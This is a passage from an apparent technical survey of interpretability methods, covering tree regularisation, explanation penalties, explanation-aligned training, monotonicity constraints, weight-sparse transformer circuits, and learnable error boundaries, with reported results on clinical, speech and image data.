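| Veto, limit of zero | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Veto, limit of 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Veto, classifier's default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
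| Retraining with an image–text matching signal | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary retraining on abstention examples | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

Retraining with the matching signal lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 points, because the 41 corrections offset most of the 62 losses.

The zero limit is guaranteed only on the calibration questions. When Zhang applied the same procedure to two other models, one lost two correct answers on the test questions and the other lost four. Ordinary retraining also did better on a second set of images not used in development, where it lost 4 of 912 answers and corrected 5. The veto with a 0.5% limit lost none there, but it declined about five percentage points fewer of the unanswerable questions than ordinary retraining did.

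## Training a neural network to behave like a small decision tree

A user may know which of a model's answers to trust without knowing how the model reaches them. Simulatability is a strict standard for understanding how a model reaches its answers. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. A list of the most important inputs does not meet this standard, because it does not show how to calculate the prediction from them.

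A person can follow how a small decision tree reaches a prediction. The tree asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 64, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Even a simple neural network involves too many multiplications for anyone to follow. Researchers have long fitted trees to trained networks to explain them, but ordinary training does not encourage simple behaviour, so a small tree may describe the network badly.

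In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) instead changed the training by adding a penalty, called tree regularisation, that favours networks whose predictions a small decision tree can reproduce. They hoped that, among the many networks with similar accuracy, some would be much easier to follow than others.

### How long a tree takes to follow

The penalty needs a number for how hard a tree is to follow. Wu and colleagues chose the average path length, which is the mean number of questions the tree asks before it reaches a prediction. If a tree settles 60% of cases after one question and the other 40% after two, its average path length is

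$$0.6\times1+0.4\times2=1.4$$

One of their published trees predicts whether a patient with sepsis is on a ventilator. It classifies 67% of the 100,852 hourly records with a single question about the patient's level of consciousness, and needs at most six questions for the rest. The average path length, calculated from the counts printed on the tree, is 1.8.

The total number of questions in the tree would be a simpler measure, but it can be high even when the tree handles most cases quickly and needs long chains of questions for only a few. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, tried penalising this total and got worse results. As they strengthened the penalty, networks tended to jump from accurate but complex to simple but inaccurate, with little in between.

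### The method step by step

1. Run the network with its current weights $W$ on a set of training inputs, and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions, not to the true labels.
3. Prune the tree by removing branches that do not improve its performance on separate validation data.
4. Calculate the tree's average path length, $\Omega(W)$.
5. Repeat these steps for many different sets of weights, and train a second, small network to predict $\Omega(W)$ from $W$.
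6. Train the main network with the second network's prediction as a penalty.
7. Collect new weights at regular intervals and retrain the second network.

The second network is necessary because $\Omega(W)$, like accuracy, has zero slope almost everywhere: a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the predictions, and therefore the tree, as they were. When a prediction does flip, the fitting procedure may choose different questions, and the path length jumps. The second network is a surrogate that replaces these flat stretches and jumps with a smooth estimate, $\hat\Omega(W;\xi)$, where $\xi$ stands for its own weights. The full objective for the main network is then

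$$\min_W\;\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\text{loss}\bigl(y_{nt},\hat y_{nt}(W)\bigr)+\lambda\,\hat\Omega(W;\xi)$$

where $n$ runs over the patients (or other sequences), $t$ runs over the time steps, and $\hat y_{nt}$ is the network's prediction. The slope of $\hat\Omega$ indicates how to change each weight to shorten the tree. The surrogate has its own objective:

$$\min_\xi\;\sum_{j=1}^{J}\bigl(\Omega(W_j)-\hat\Omega(W_j;\xi)\bigr)^2+\epsilon\lVert\xi\rVert^2$$

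Each of the surrogate's $J$ training examples pairs a full set of weights for the main network with the path length of the tree fitted to that network. Wu and colleagues typically used 50 pairs for artificial data and 100 for real data. Their surrogate had a single layer of 25 hidden units.

In the 2021 paper, they also tried to do without a surrogate. Estimating the slope by making small changes and refitting the tree took too much computation, and search methods that don't need a slope often got stuck at points that depended on where they started.

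### When the second network is out of date

The second network has little training data. Each step of the main network's training supplies only one new example, which may consist of thousands of weights. Old examples also become less relevant as the main network's weights move away from their starting values. A second network trained on them may predict that a change shortens the tree when it lengthens it, in which case the penalty reduces accuracy without making the main network simpler.

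To prevent this, Wu and colleagues discarded old examples and retrained the surrogate every 25 passes through the data. They also trained it on randomly chosen weights and on weights from separate runs without the penalty. A larger surrogate did not help. With 100 hidden units, it predicted path lengths very well for a short time and then quickly got worse.

The first paper describes the procedure as robust. With a strong penalty, seven of ten runs on artificial data ended with trees of exactly the same structure. But Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, report that the surrogate's accuracy was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Repeated runs often ended with different networks, which made the method unreliable. They identified three remedies:

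- They created extra examples by mixing recent sets of weights in random proportions and fitting a tree to each mixture. This cut the surrogate's mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015.
- They fixed the random seed of the tree-fitting software, which could otherwise produce trees of different lengths for the same network. This cut the error from 0.116 to 0.024.
- They pruned every tree, because trees of many different lengths can make the same predictions.

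Even with these changes, tree regularisation has no theoretical guarantee. If the main network's weights change suddenly, the penalty may push them the wrong way until the next retraining.

Frequently retraining the surrogate also takes time. On speech data, a pass that included retraining took 3,977 seconds, compared with 2,117 for a pass with an ordinary penalty. Retraining only every 25 passes reduced the average to 2,191 seconds per pass. In later tests on intensive-care data, however, training the surrogate once took 21 seconds, about nine times as long as an ordinary pass.

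### Results on artificial data

Wu and colleagues compared tree regularisation with two common penalties, L2 (the sum of the squared weights) and L1 (the sum of their absolute values). The first test used 500 points in a square, divided into two classes by a parabola. Some labels near the parabola were flipped to encourage overfitting. Strong L1 or L2 penalties reduced the network's boundary to a straight line, which separated the classes poorly. Tree regularisation produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical steps. At path lengths below 5, it achieved a higher AUROC than either L1 or L2.

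In the second test, a simulated process generated sequences of 14 on-or-off features. The label was positive only when the process was in its first hidden state and the first feature was on. Under a strong penalty, a tree could mimic the network by checking whether the first feature was on, the fourth was on and the fifth was off. This is close to the true rule, because only two of the five hidden states can turn on the fourth feature, and the first state never turns on the fifth. With tree regularisation, the network reached an AUROC of about 0.9 at a path length of 10, while L1 and L2 regularisation needed a path length of more than 25 to reach the same AUROC.

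### Results on sepsis, HIV and speech

The tests on real data used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are networks that read a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. There were three tasks:

- Sepsis: 35 hourly measurements for 11,786 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, with five outcomes to predict. These were death in hospital, death within 90 days, use of a ventilator, and two measures of the dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).
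- HIV: 40 measurements per visit for 53,236 patients, with 15 outcomes, such as whether a treatment suppressed the virus.
- Speech: recordings of 630 speakers, in which the network had to detect consonants that stop the flow of air, such as "b" and "g".

At equal path lengths, tree-regularised networks usually ranked cases better than networks with L1 or L2 penalties. For sepsis, the gain in AUROC was 0.05 to 0.1 at path lengths between 2 and 10. For speech, the gain was about the same at path lengths between 20 and 30. For the HIV task of predicting a dangerously low count of CD4 immune cells, it was 0.03 to 0.15 at path lengths of 10 to 15. For predicting which patients would have trouble taking their medication as prescribed, the gain was at most 0.05, and every method did poorly at path lengths below 19.

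The next table compares these networks with simpler models. The medium and strong penalties are $\lambda=2{,}000$ and $5{,}000$ for sepsis and HIV, and $500$ and $1{,}000$ for speech. The path lengths for sepsis and HIV are sums over several outcomes. For models that are not trees, the path length is that of a tree fitted to their predictions.

| Model | Sepsis: AUROC, ventilator | Sepsis: path length | HIV: AUROC, death | HIV: path length | Speech: AUROC | Speech: path length |
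|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.824 | 32.5 | 0.703 | 38.9 | 0.775 | 23.5 |
| Tree trained on the data | 0.851 | 76.2 | 0.760 | 62.2 | 0.867 | 59.2 |
| GRU, no tree penalty | 0.878 | 94.2 | 0.822 | 67.2 | 0.962 | 69.0 |
| GRU, medium penalty | 0.834 | 48.2 | 0.817 | 49.8 | 0.900 | 28.4 |
| GRU, strong penalty | 0.675 | 26.1 | 0.758 | 23.9 | 0.708 | 17.2 |

The HIV results are the most favourable. With the strong penalty, the network predicted death about as well as the tree trained on the data, with paths well under half as long. For sepsis, a light penalty ($\lambda=70$) shortened the paths from 94.2 to 61.0 and raised the AUROC for ventilator use slightly to 0.881. With the medium penalty, the network was only 0.01 ahead of logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of the same 35 measurements. With the strong penalty, it did much worse than logistic regression.

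The path lengths in the table are best used for comparing models, not for counting questions. Wu and colleagues published four of the five trees for the sepsis network with the medium penalty. The counts printed on those four trees give average path lengths that total only 8.4, while the table gives 48.2 for all five. The papers do not explain the difference, which may come from how the trees were grown and pruned for each purpose. Both papers give the size of the sepsis test set as 294 patients, but the other figures imply 2,947, so a digit is probably missing.

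A sepsis specialist reviewed the trees and found the one for ventilator use sensible, because most of its questions concerned breathing. The tree for death in hospital assigned a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some patients with it. This led to hypotheses about information missing from the records. The trees can therefore prompt useful questions, but one expert's opinion does not establish that simpler models help users make better decisions.

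Wu and colleagues also combined the GRU with a hidden Markov model, which sorts each time step into one of a fixed number of states. The GRU only corrected the Markov model's errors, and the penalty applied only to the GRU. For ventilator use, this hybrid reached an AUROC of 0.88 at a path length of 28, compared with a path length of 60 for a GRU alone.

But that path length leaves out the Markov model, which a person would also have to follow. On the speech data, a hybrid with 50 states had an AUROC of 0.913 at a path length of zero, meaning that a tree would need no splits to mimic the GRU. A tree fitted to a 50-state Markov model alone had an average path length of 64.

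### A separate tree for each kind of patient

Doctors do not expect the same rules to apply to patients recovering from surgery and patients with heart disease, so a network forced to behave like one small decision tree may become inaccurate for both groups. Regional tree regularisation addresses this by dividing the inputs into regions chosen in advance, ideally by experts, and fitting a separate tree to the network's predictions in each region.

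Adding up the regions' path lengths is the obvious penalty, but it works badly. Suppose one region needs two questions and another needs six. Training can cut the total from eight to six by giving everyone in the simpler region the same answer, which leaves the complex region as hard to follow as before. Wu and colleagues therefore penalised only the region with the longest average path:

$$\max_r\,\Omega_r(W)$$

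where $\Omega_r(W)$ is the average path length in region $r$. This protected the simpler regions, but training could oscillate, with two regions taking turns to become simpler and more complex. On four public datasets it took about 900 passes through the data, nine times as many as the other penalties.

Their solution was sparsemax, a function that spreads the penalty over the few most complex regions:

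$$\sum_r p_r\,\Omega_r(W),\qquad p_r=\max\bigl(\Omega_r(W)-\tau,\,0\bigr)$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the value that makes the weights $p_r$ add up to 1. For regions with path lengths of 5.0, 4.6 and 2.0, $\tau$ is 4.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Training then simplifies the first two regions together and puts no penalty on the third. In general, a region gets no weight if its average path is at least one question shorter than the longest. Each region needs its own surrogate because its path length, like that of a single tree, is not differentiable.

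An artificial test with five regions, 250 noisy training points and 5,000 test points shows the differences:

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length per region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all regions | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Regional, sum | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Regional, longest only | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| Regional, sparsemax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The single tree had the shortest paths but missed much of the pattern. Sparsemax was about as good as penalising only the longest path and trained roughly ten times faster.

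For the intensive-care data, the networks predicted which of four treatments a patient was receiving: vasopressors, sedation, ventilation or kidney support. Doctors suggested defining the regions either by the severity of organ failure or by the type of care unit. With either division, regional networks had the highest AUROC over a range of short path lengths. Networks trained to match a single tree often stayed almost as complex as those without a penalty, and for some treatments they had both low accuracy and long paths.

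The regional trees differed in ways a doctor might expect. For patients with severe organ failure, the ventilation tree tested only whether their consciousness score was below about 13 out of 15. For those with the mildest organ failure, it first tested how much oxygen they were receiving. An intensive-care specialist said that the regions matched his categories of patients. He also asked for changes, such as moving oxygen higher up the tree and defining new regions by both organ failure and ventilation.

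For HIV, the regions grouped patients by their initial CD4 count: below 200 cells per cubic millimetre, 200 to 300, 300 to 500, and above 500. Regional networks again predicted better at short path lengths. An HIV specialist noted that the trees for patients with weaker immunity included more drugs, which fits the more aggressive treatment such patients need.

The results on the four public datasets are less relevant to users because a clustering algorithm defined the regions, although the paper calls it essential that regions correspond to categories people understand. Without such categories, a user would not know which tree applies.

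### When the tree is wrong about the network

A tree can explain a network only to the extent that the two make the same predictions, and fidelity is the share of cases on which they do. In the first paper by Wu and colleagues, fidelity on test data was mostly between 85% and 90%. It ranged from 81%, for deaths in hospital among patients with sepsis, to 93%. Regional trees had an average fidelity of 89% over six datasets.

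One objection is that nobody knows what the network is doing when the tree gives a different answer. If the network makes a harmful mistake in one of those cases, the tree does not help to find the cause.

Wu and colleagues reply that perfect fidelity would be undesirable, since the network should be free to use more complicated reasoning on cases a small tree cannot handle. They add that a user can run both the network and the tree on every case and be more cautious when they disagree. A developer can raise fidelity by strengthening the penalty, but this makes the network less accurate.

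Running both models identifies the unexplained cases, but the tree cannot explain the network's answers where the network is right and it is wrong. As with the old and new versions of a classifier, any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where the two disagree. With a fidelity of 90%, they disagree on 100 of 1,000 cases. If the network is right on 70 of these and the tree on 30, the network is four percentage points more accurate, but the tree explains none of those 70 correct answers.

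The tree and the network can also reach the same answer in different ways. A doctor who asks what would change if the patient's oxygen level fell could then get different answers from the two models.

High fidelity is also less impressive when the network gives almost every record the same answer. In the published tree for the highest vasopressor dose, the network had given the same answer for 98% of the hourly training records. A tree with no questions that always gave that answer would have matched the network on all of these. The reported fidelity for that outcome was 93%, measured on test data with a smaller network. A useful report would compare each fidelity with that of a tree that always gives the network's most common answer.

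Even if the tree is not used in place of the network, tree regularisation might help by making the network's behaviour more regular, and so easier to examine with other tools. This is plausible, but the clinicians in these studies examined only the trees.

### Why not use the tree itself?

Even if people are going to rely on the tree, a developer may want to keep the network because it can be more accurate. In the table above, a tree trained directly on the data had a lower AUROC than the unpenalised network by 0.03 for ventilator use, 0.06 for HIV deaths and almost 0.10 for speech. On speech, the network with the medium penalty also had a higher AUROC than the directly trained tree, with less than half the path length.

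However, a tree fitted to a regularised network differs from one trained directly on the data. Wu and colleagues compared the two on vasopressor use in intensive care. The trees fitted to networks reached a higher AUROC at shorter path lengths, especially in the middle of the range, and under a strong penalty they performed much like the networks. In the earlier regional study, an HIV specialist who saw one tree of each kind preferred the network's tree because its questions captured more genetic information about the virus.

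This suggests using the network to train a better tree. If people must be able to follow every prediction, the developer can deploy that tree alone, which removes the fidelity problem because the network no longer makes predictions. If accuracy matters more, the developer can deploy the network and send cases where it disagrees with the tree to a person. Another approach builds the tree into the network. Wu and colleagues cite work from 2020 that replaces a network's final layer with a tree that gradient descent can train, and they regard it as complementary to their own.

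The comparison with directly trained trees may also be somewhat unfair, because the trees published for sepsis use only the current hour's measurements, while the GRU also uses information from earlier hours. A tree that could test whether a patient's blood pressure had been falling might close part of the gap. On tabular data without a time element, such as the credit records that Rudin and colleagues used, a small tree was already almost as accurate as much more complex models.

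Some problems do not suit any kind of tree. In 2021, Wu and colleagues judged that people might follow an average path of up to 10 questions, but that more than 20 would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. The first paper had accepted up to 25. On speech, Wu and colleagues could shorten the path only from about 60 questions to 30 before losing too much accuracy, and they concede that 30 is still not interpretable.

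The tree's questions must also mean something to the person reading them. Questions about single pixels don't, so for images of handwritten digits and clothing, Wu and colleagues divided each picture into boxes of several sizes and based the tree's questions on the average brightness of each box. The network still took the individual pixels as input. At short and medium path lengths, the regularised networks were more accurate than the alternatives, particularly on clothing. Wu and colleagues doubt that simple boxes would be enough for more varied photographs such as those in ImageNet.

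## Controlling which inputs and internal parts a model relies on

Tree regularisation favours networks that a short tree can mimic, but it does not control which inputs the tree uses. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model meant to decide which pneumonia patients needed care first. It treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, although pneumonia is more dangerous for people with asthma. Patients with asthma had done better in the training data because hospitals had given them better care. Since this pattern was real, more data from the same hospitals would not have corrected the model, and someone had to add the missing medical knowledge.

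### Penalising inputs that should not matter

Ross and colleagues use the input gradient, which is the slope of the model's output with respect to each input. A large slope means that a small change to that input would change the prediction. A person marks the inputs that should not matter, and training penalises their slopes:

$$L(w)+\lambda\sum_n\sum_d\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p_{nk}\Bigr)^2$$

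Here $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person marked input $d$ as irrelevant in example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The model's probability for class $k$ is $p_{nk}$. This penalty is differentiable, so unlike a tree's path length, it needs no surrogate.

A linear model with two inputs shows the effect. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The first input is genuine but noisy: it equals $y$ plus noise with a variance of 0.25. The second is a shortcut that equals $y$ in every training example but is random in use. The input gradient of a linear model is simply its weights, so marking $x_2$ as irrelevant adds $\lambda w_2^2$. With squared error as the loss, training minimises

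$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2+0.25\,w_1^2+\lambda w_2^2$$

which is lowest at $w_1=4\lambda/(5\lambda+1)$ and $w_2=1/(5\lambda+1)$.

| $\lambda$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Training error | Error when $x_2$ is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Without the penalty, the model uses only the shortcut, and its error once deployed is above 1, the error of a model that always predicts 0. As $\lambda$ grows, the weight moves from the shortcut to the genuine input.

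Each increase in $\lambda$ raises training error, and would also raise error on validation data that contain the same shortcut. Choosing the $\lambda$ with the lowest validation error, as is usual, would therefore give $\lambda = 0$. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda$ until the penalty and the log loss are about equal in size. In their tests, changing $\lambda$ by a factor of ten from this value made little difference, but with a far larger $\lambda$ the model did no better than guessing.

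Deleting $x_2$ would have solved this problem too. A penalty is more useful when the misleading input is in a different place in each example, or when the marks are too imprecise to justify removing anything.

In their main test, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network's accuracy fell to 55%, from 96% on the original images. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored the original accuracy.

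In a second test, the researchers joined measurements of iris flowers to medical records about breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. Without the penalty, average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. With the penalty on those measurements, removing them barely changed accuracy.

Marking inputs takes work. On artificial images that two different rules could classify, the network always learned the same rule. Getting it to learn the other rule required marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty marked images were enough when every mini-batch included some of them.

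When nobody knows which inputs are misleading, Ross and colleagues train a series of models, penalising each new one for relying on the inputs its predecessors relied on most. An expert then chooses among them. The method searches for the many equally accurate models that ordinary training rarely finds. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already matched the original accuracy, but on a set of newsgroup messages, the accuracy of successive models on new data was unstable.

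### Penalising an input's contribution

A slope describes only small changes to one input at a time. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalise an input's contribution to the prediction instead. They use contextual decomposition, a method that follows a group of inputs through the network's layers and splits the final score into the group's share, $\beta$, and everything else. In the linear model above, the share of $x_2$ would be $w_2x_2$. The objective is

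$$L(w)+\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\bigl\lVert\beta(x_{i,S})-t_{i,S}\bigr\rVert_1$$

where $S$ is a group of inputs in example $i$, $t_{i,S}$ is the contribution a person thinks it should have, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. The target is zero for anything the model should ignore. This penalty needs much less memory than one on gradients, and it can cover combinations of inputs.

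Their most realistic test used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them and none of the cancers did, so an ordinary network learned to rely on the patches. The researchers located the patches automatically by colour and set the patches' target contribution to zero.

| Training | AUROC, images without patches | AUROC, all images |
|---|---|---|
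| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, after removing training images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contribution penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The contribution penalty did best, but it scored only 0.01 better than leaving out the images with patches. The comparison puts the gradient penalty at a disadvantage, because the researchers could not try many settings for it due to memory limits.

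How well a penalty works also depends on the form of the shortcut. On a version of the digits with grey squares, both penalties raised accuracy from 60% to 97% or more. In a harder test, each digit had its own colour in training and the colours were inverted in the test images. The ordinary network and the one with the gradient penalty both scored 0.2%. Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape, and raised accuracy to 31%.

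The same penalty can also increase reliance on an input. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, an ordinary network wrongly labelled 47% of black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 22% of white defendants. Withholding race from the inputs changed the rates only to 44% and 23%. Using the penalty to increase the network's reliance on race and its interactions lowered the rates to 39% and 20%, with no loss of accuracy.

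### When the explanation changes and the model does not

A penalty on explanations controls the model only if the explanation describes what the model does. Suppose an input $x$ is 1 when a photograph contains a patch and 0 when it does not, and the network computes the score

$$50\,\bigl[\max(0,\,x-0.4)-\max(0,\,x-0.6)\bigr]-5$$

The score is $-5$ without a patch and $+5$ with one, so the patch raises the probability of "benign" from 0.7% to 99.3%. But the slope is exactly zero in both cases, because the score changes only when the patch input is between 0.4 and 0.6, where there are no examples. The input-gradient penalty is therefore zero even though the model relies only on the patch, and such a model can be built with just two ordinary network units.

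A model can also switch to relying on an input that nobody marked. Rieger and colleagues noticed that their penalty seemed to work less well on patches close in colour to white skin, probably because those patches were harder to locate.

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three trained image classifiers to keep their accuracy but change their saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. To change the maps, they used a penalty term computed from them, the same kind of term that Ross and colleagues use to improve a model.

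Fine-tuning changed the explanation maps radically while reducing accuracy only slightly. For example, it could move the highlighted pixels to another part of the image. The effect held across the whole validation set and for explanation methods that were not used in the fine-tuning.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a model can be altered to produce any chosen explanation without changing its predicted probabilities on any data point. In the two-thermometer example from the discussion of regularisation, models with very different weights, and therefore very different input gradients, make identical predictions as long as the two readings agree. Real data have many directions like the difference between those readings, in which the inputs never vary. A developer can change a model's gradients in these directions without affecting its predictions on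 the data, and could use this to hide the model's use of race.

An explanation that looks better after training is weak evidence that the model has stopped using a shortcut, especially if the training penalty was based on the same kind of explanation. Better evidence comes from changing the suspect input and checking whether the predictions change, or from testing the model on data where the shortcut no longer works.

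### Results on shifted data

The tests with grey squares and coloured digits meet this standard, but the researchers planted those shortcuts themselves and knew exactly what to penalise. For text classifiers, a harder case, people usually mark the words that justify a label (the rationale), and training pushes the model's explanations towards those words.

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) trained models in this way to judge whether film reviews were positive, then tested them on four other collections of reviews, including ones from Amazon and Yelp. None of the measures taken on the original data, such as how well explanations matched the rationales, correlated with accuracy on the new collections. The training rationales were produced automatically, so rationales carefully marked by people might work better.

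By contrast, the method in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) matched or improved on ordinary training for most of the shifted datasets it was tested on. The method also trains for robustness, so the explanations alone may not account for these results. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reviews earlier studies and reports mixed findings. One study found that rationales reduced gender bias in hate-speech detection and helped models generalise to new domains, another found no reliable gain on new domains, and a third used readers' eye movements as a guide and mostly found no improvement.

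Explanation penalties seem to help when a developer can name a specific shortcut. Marking the words a model should rely on is less direct, because it does not identify what the model would otherwise get wrong.

### Training a model to suit its explanations

The penalties so far change what a model relies on. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, let the data determine what the model relies on and try to make after-the-fact explanations, such as those from LIME, more accurate. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs for similar inputs. If those outputs are strongly nonlinear, no linear model fits them well and the explanation is misleading.

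For each training example, their method samples $m$ nearby points $x'_j$, records the network's predictions $f(x'_j)$, fits the best linear model to them, and penalises the error that remains:

$$\min_\beta\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\bigl(f(x'_j)-\beta^{\top}x'_j\bigr)^2$$

The penalty discourages bends but not steepness. If the network computes $10x$, a line fits perfectly and the penalty is zero. If it computes $x^2$, the values at −1, 0 and 1 are 1, 0 and 1, so the best-fitting line is flat at two thirds and the penalty is 0.22.

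On seven regression datasets, the error of LIME's explanations on new data fell by 28% to 97%, while predictions stayed about as accurate or improved slightly. For predicting deaths in hospital, explanation error at least halved with no effect on accuracy. The full method becomes slow with many inputs, so Plumb and colleagues also offer a faster version that varies one randomly chosen input at a time, though it helped less on average.

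They then tested the explanations on people. Sixty Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, 54 of whom were included in the analysis, had to raise a predicted house price to a target by changing one input at a time. The explanation showed how much each change should raise the price. Participants needed 8.00 steps on average with the penalised model and 11.45 with an ordinary one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose the penalised model's, 11 chose the ordinary model's and 15 had no preference.

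This is good evidence that the explanations predicted the model's behaviour better. However, the interface hid the input names, so nobody could use knowledge of houses to notice that the model was wrong. Plumb and colleagues warn that their method does not protect explanations from manipulation, and that explanations may lead people to trust a model too much.

### Fixing the direction of an effect

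Sometimes people know the direction of an effect but not its size. A monotonicity constraint requires that raising a given input never lowers the score when everything else stays the same. For a differentiable model $f$ and input $d$, this means

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\ge0\quad\text{for every possible }x$$

A developer can approximate it with a penalty on slopes of the wrong sign:

$$\lambda\sum_n\max\Bigl(0,\,-\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{nd}}\Bigr)^2$$

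This checks the slope only at the training examples, so the score can still fall between them. Building the constraint into the model is safer. In a linear model, keeping the input's weight at or above zero is enough. In a neural network, it is enough to keep every weight on every path from the input to the output at or above zero and to use units whose output never falls as their input rises. Cotter and colleagues' constraints on pairs of weights served the same purpose.

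A constraint of this kind would have stopped the pneumonia model from treating asthma as protective, but the model would not have learned that asthma is dangerous. If the data favour a negative weight in a logistic regression, the best permitted weight is zero, so asthma would have no direct effect on the risk score. The model could still lower the score through a related input, such as a prescription for an inhaler. Getting the size of the effect right requires better data or a stated target, as in the penalties that encode doctors' knowledge of risk factors.

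The assumed direction also has to hold across the input's whole range. Risk of death may rise with body temperature among patients with a fever, but very low temperatures are dangerous too, and a model constrained so that risk can only rise with temperature cannot represent this.

### Making the internals sparse enough to trace

None of these methods shows how a network computes its answer. In an ordinary language model, each neuron is connected to thousands of others and most neurons seem to do several jobs at once. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, trained small language models in which almost all weights are zero. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) The idea amounts to a constraint on the number of non-zero weights, written $\lVert w\rVert_0$:

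$$\min_w\;L(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert w\rVert_0\le k$$

This count has no useful gradient, so the researchers limit it directly. After each training step, they keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. If they keep two of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.1, the result is 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. They start training with all weights in use and usually tighten the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

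To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of internal parts, called a circuit, that could do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on its training text.

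One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes the two types. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction is stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, but each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day.

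Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on three language tasks in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one task. But the search could find circuits that the full model does not use. When Drori changed a pronoun task so that the "right" answers were meaningless, the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate.

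In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right. He attributes this to the search method, not to sparse training. He also froze the unused parts at zero instead of at their average, which may have made the problem worse.

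Other work from 2026 gives some support to sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Removing weights after training may not bring the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that removing weights from a trained image classifier divided the weights into more separate groups, but the circuits for individual classes were no smaller and overlapped just as much.

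Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total size, making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists the cost and the limit on size as unsolved. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights, but its sparsest setting allowed a tenth of them, roughly 42 million, to be non-zero.

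Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to become as capable as leading models, so they have begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with extra layers that translate between the internal signals of the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

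## Making errors predictable and training for joint decisions

Tracing a network's circuits can help predict its failures, but it is slow. People who only need to know when to rely on a model can instead learn its error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. For example, a clerk can notice that a model fails on foreign-currency claims without knowing why it does.

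### Short and clean error boundaries

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines two properties that should make an error boundary easier to learn. One is parsimony, which is how short a description of the errors can be. If a model fails only on old patients with high blood pressure, the description needs one group with two conditions. If the model also fails on young patients with low blood pressure, the description needs a second group and is less parsimonious.

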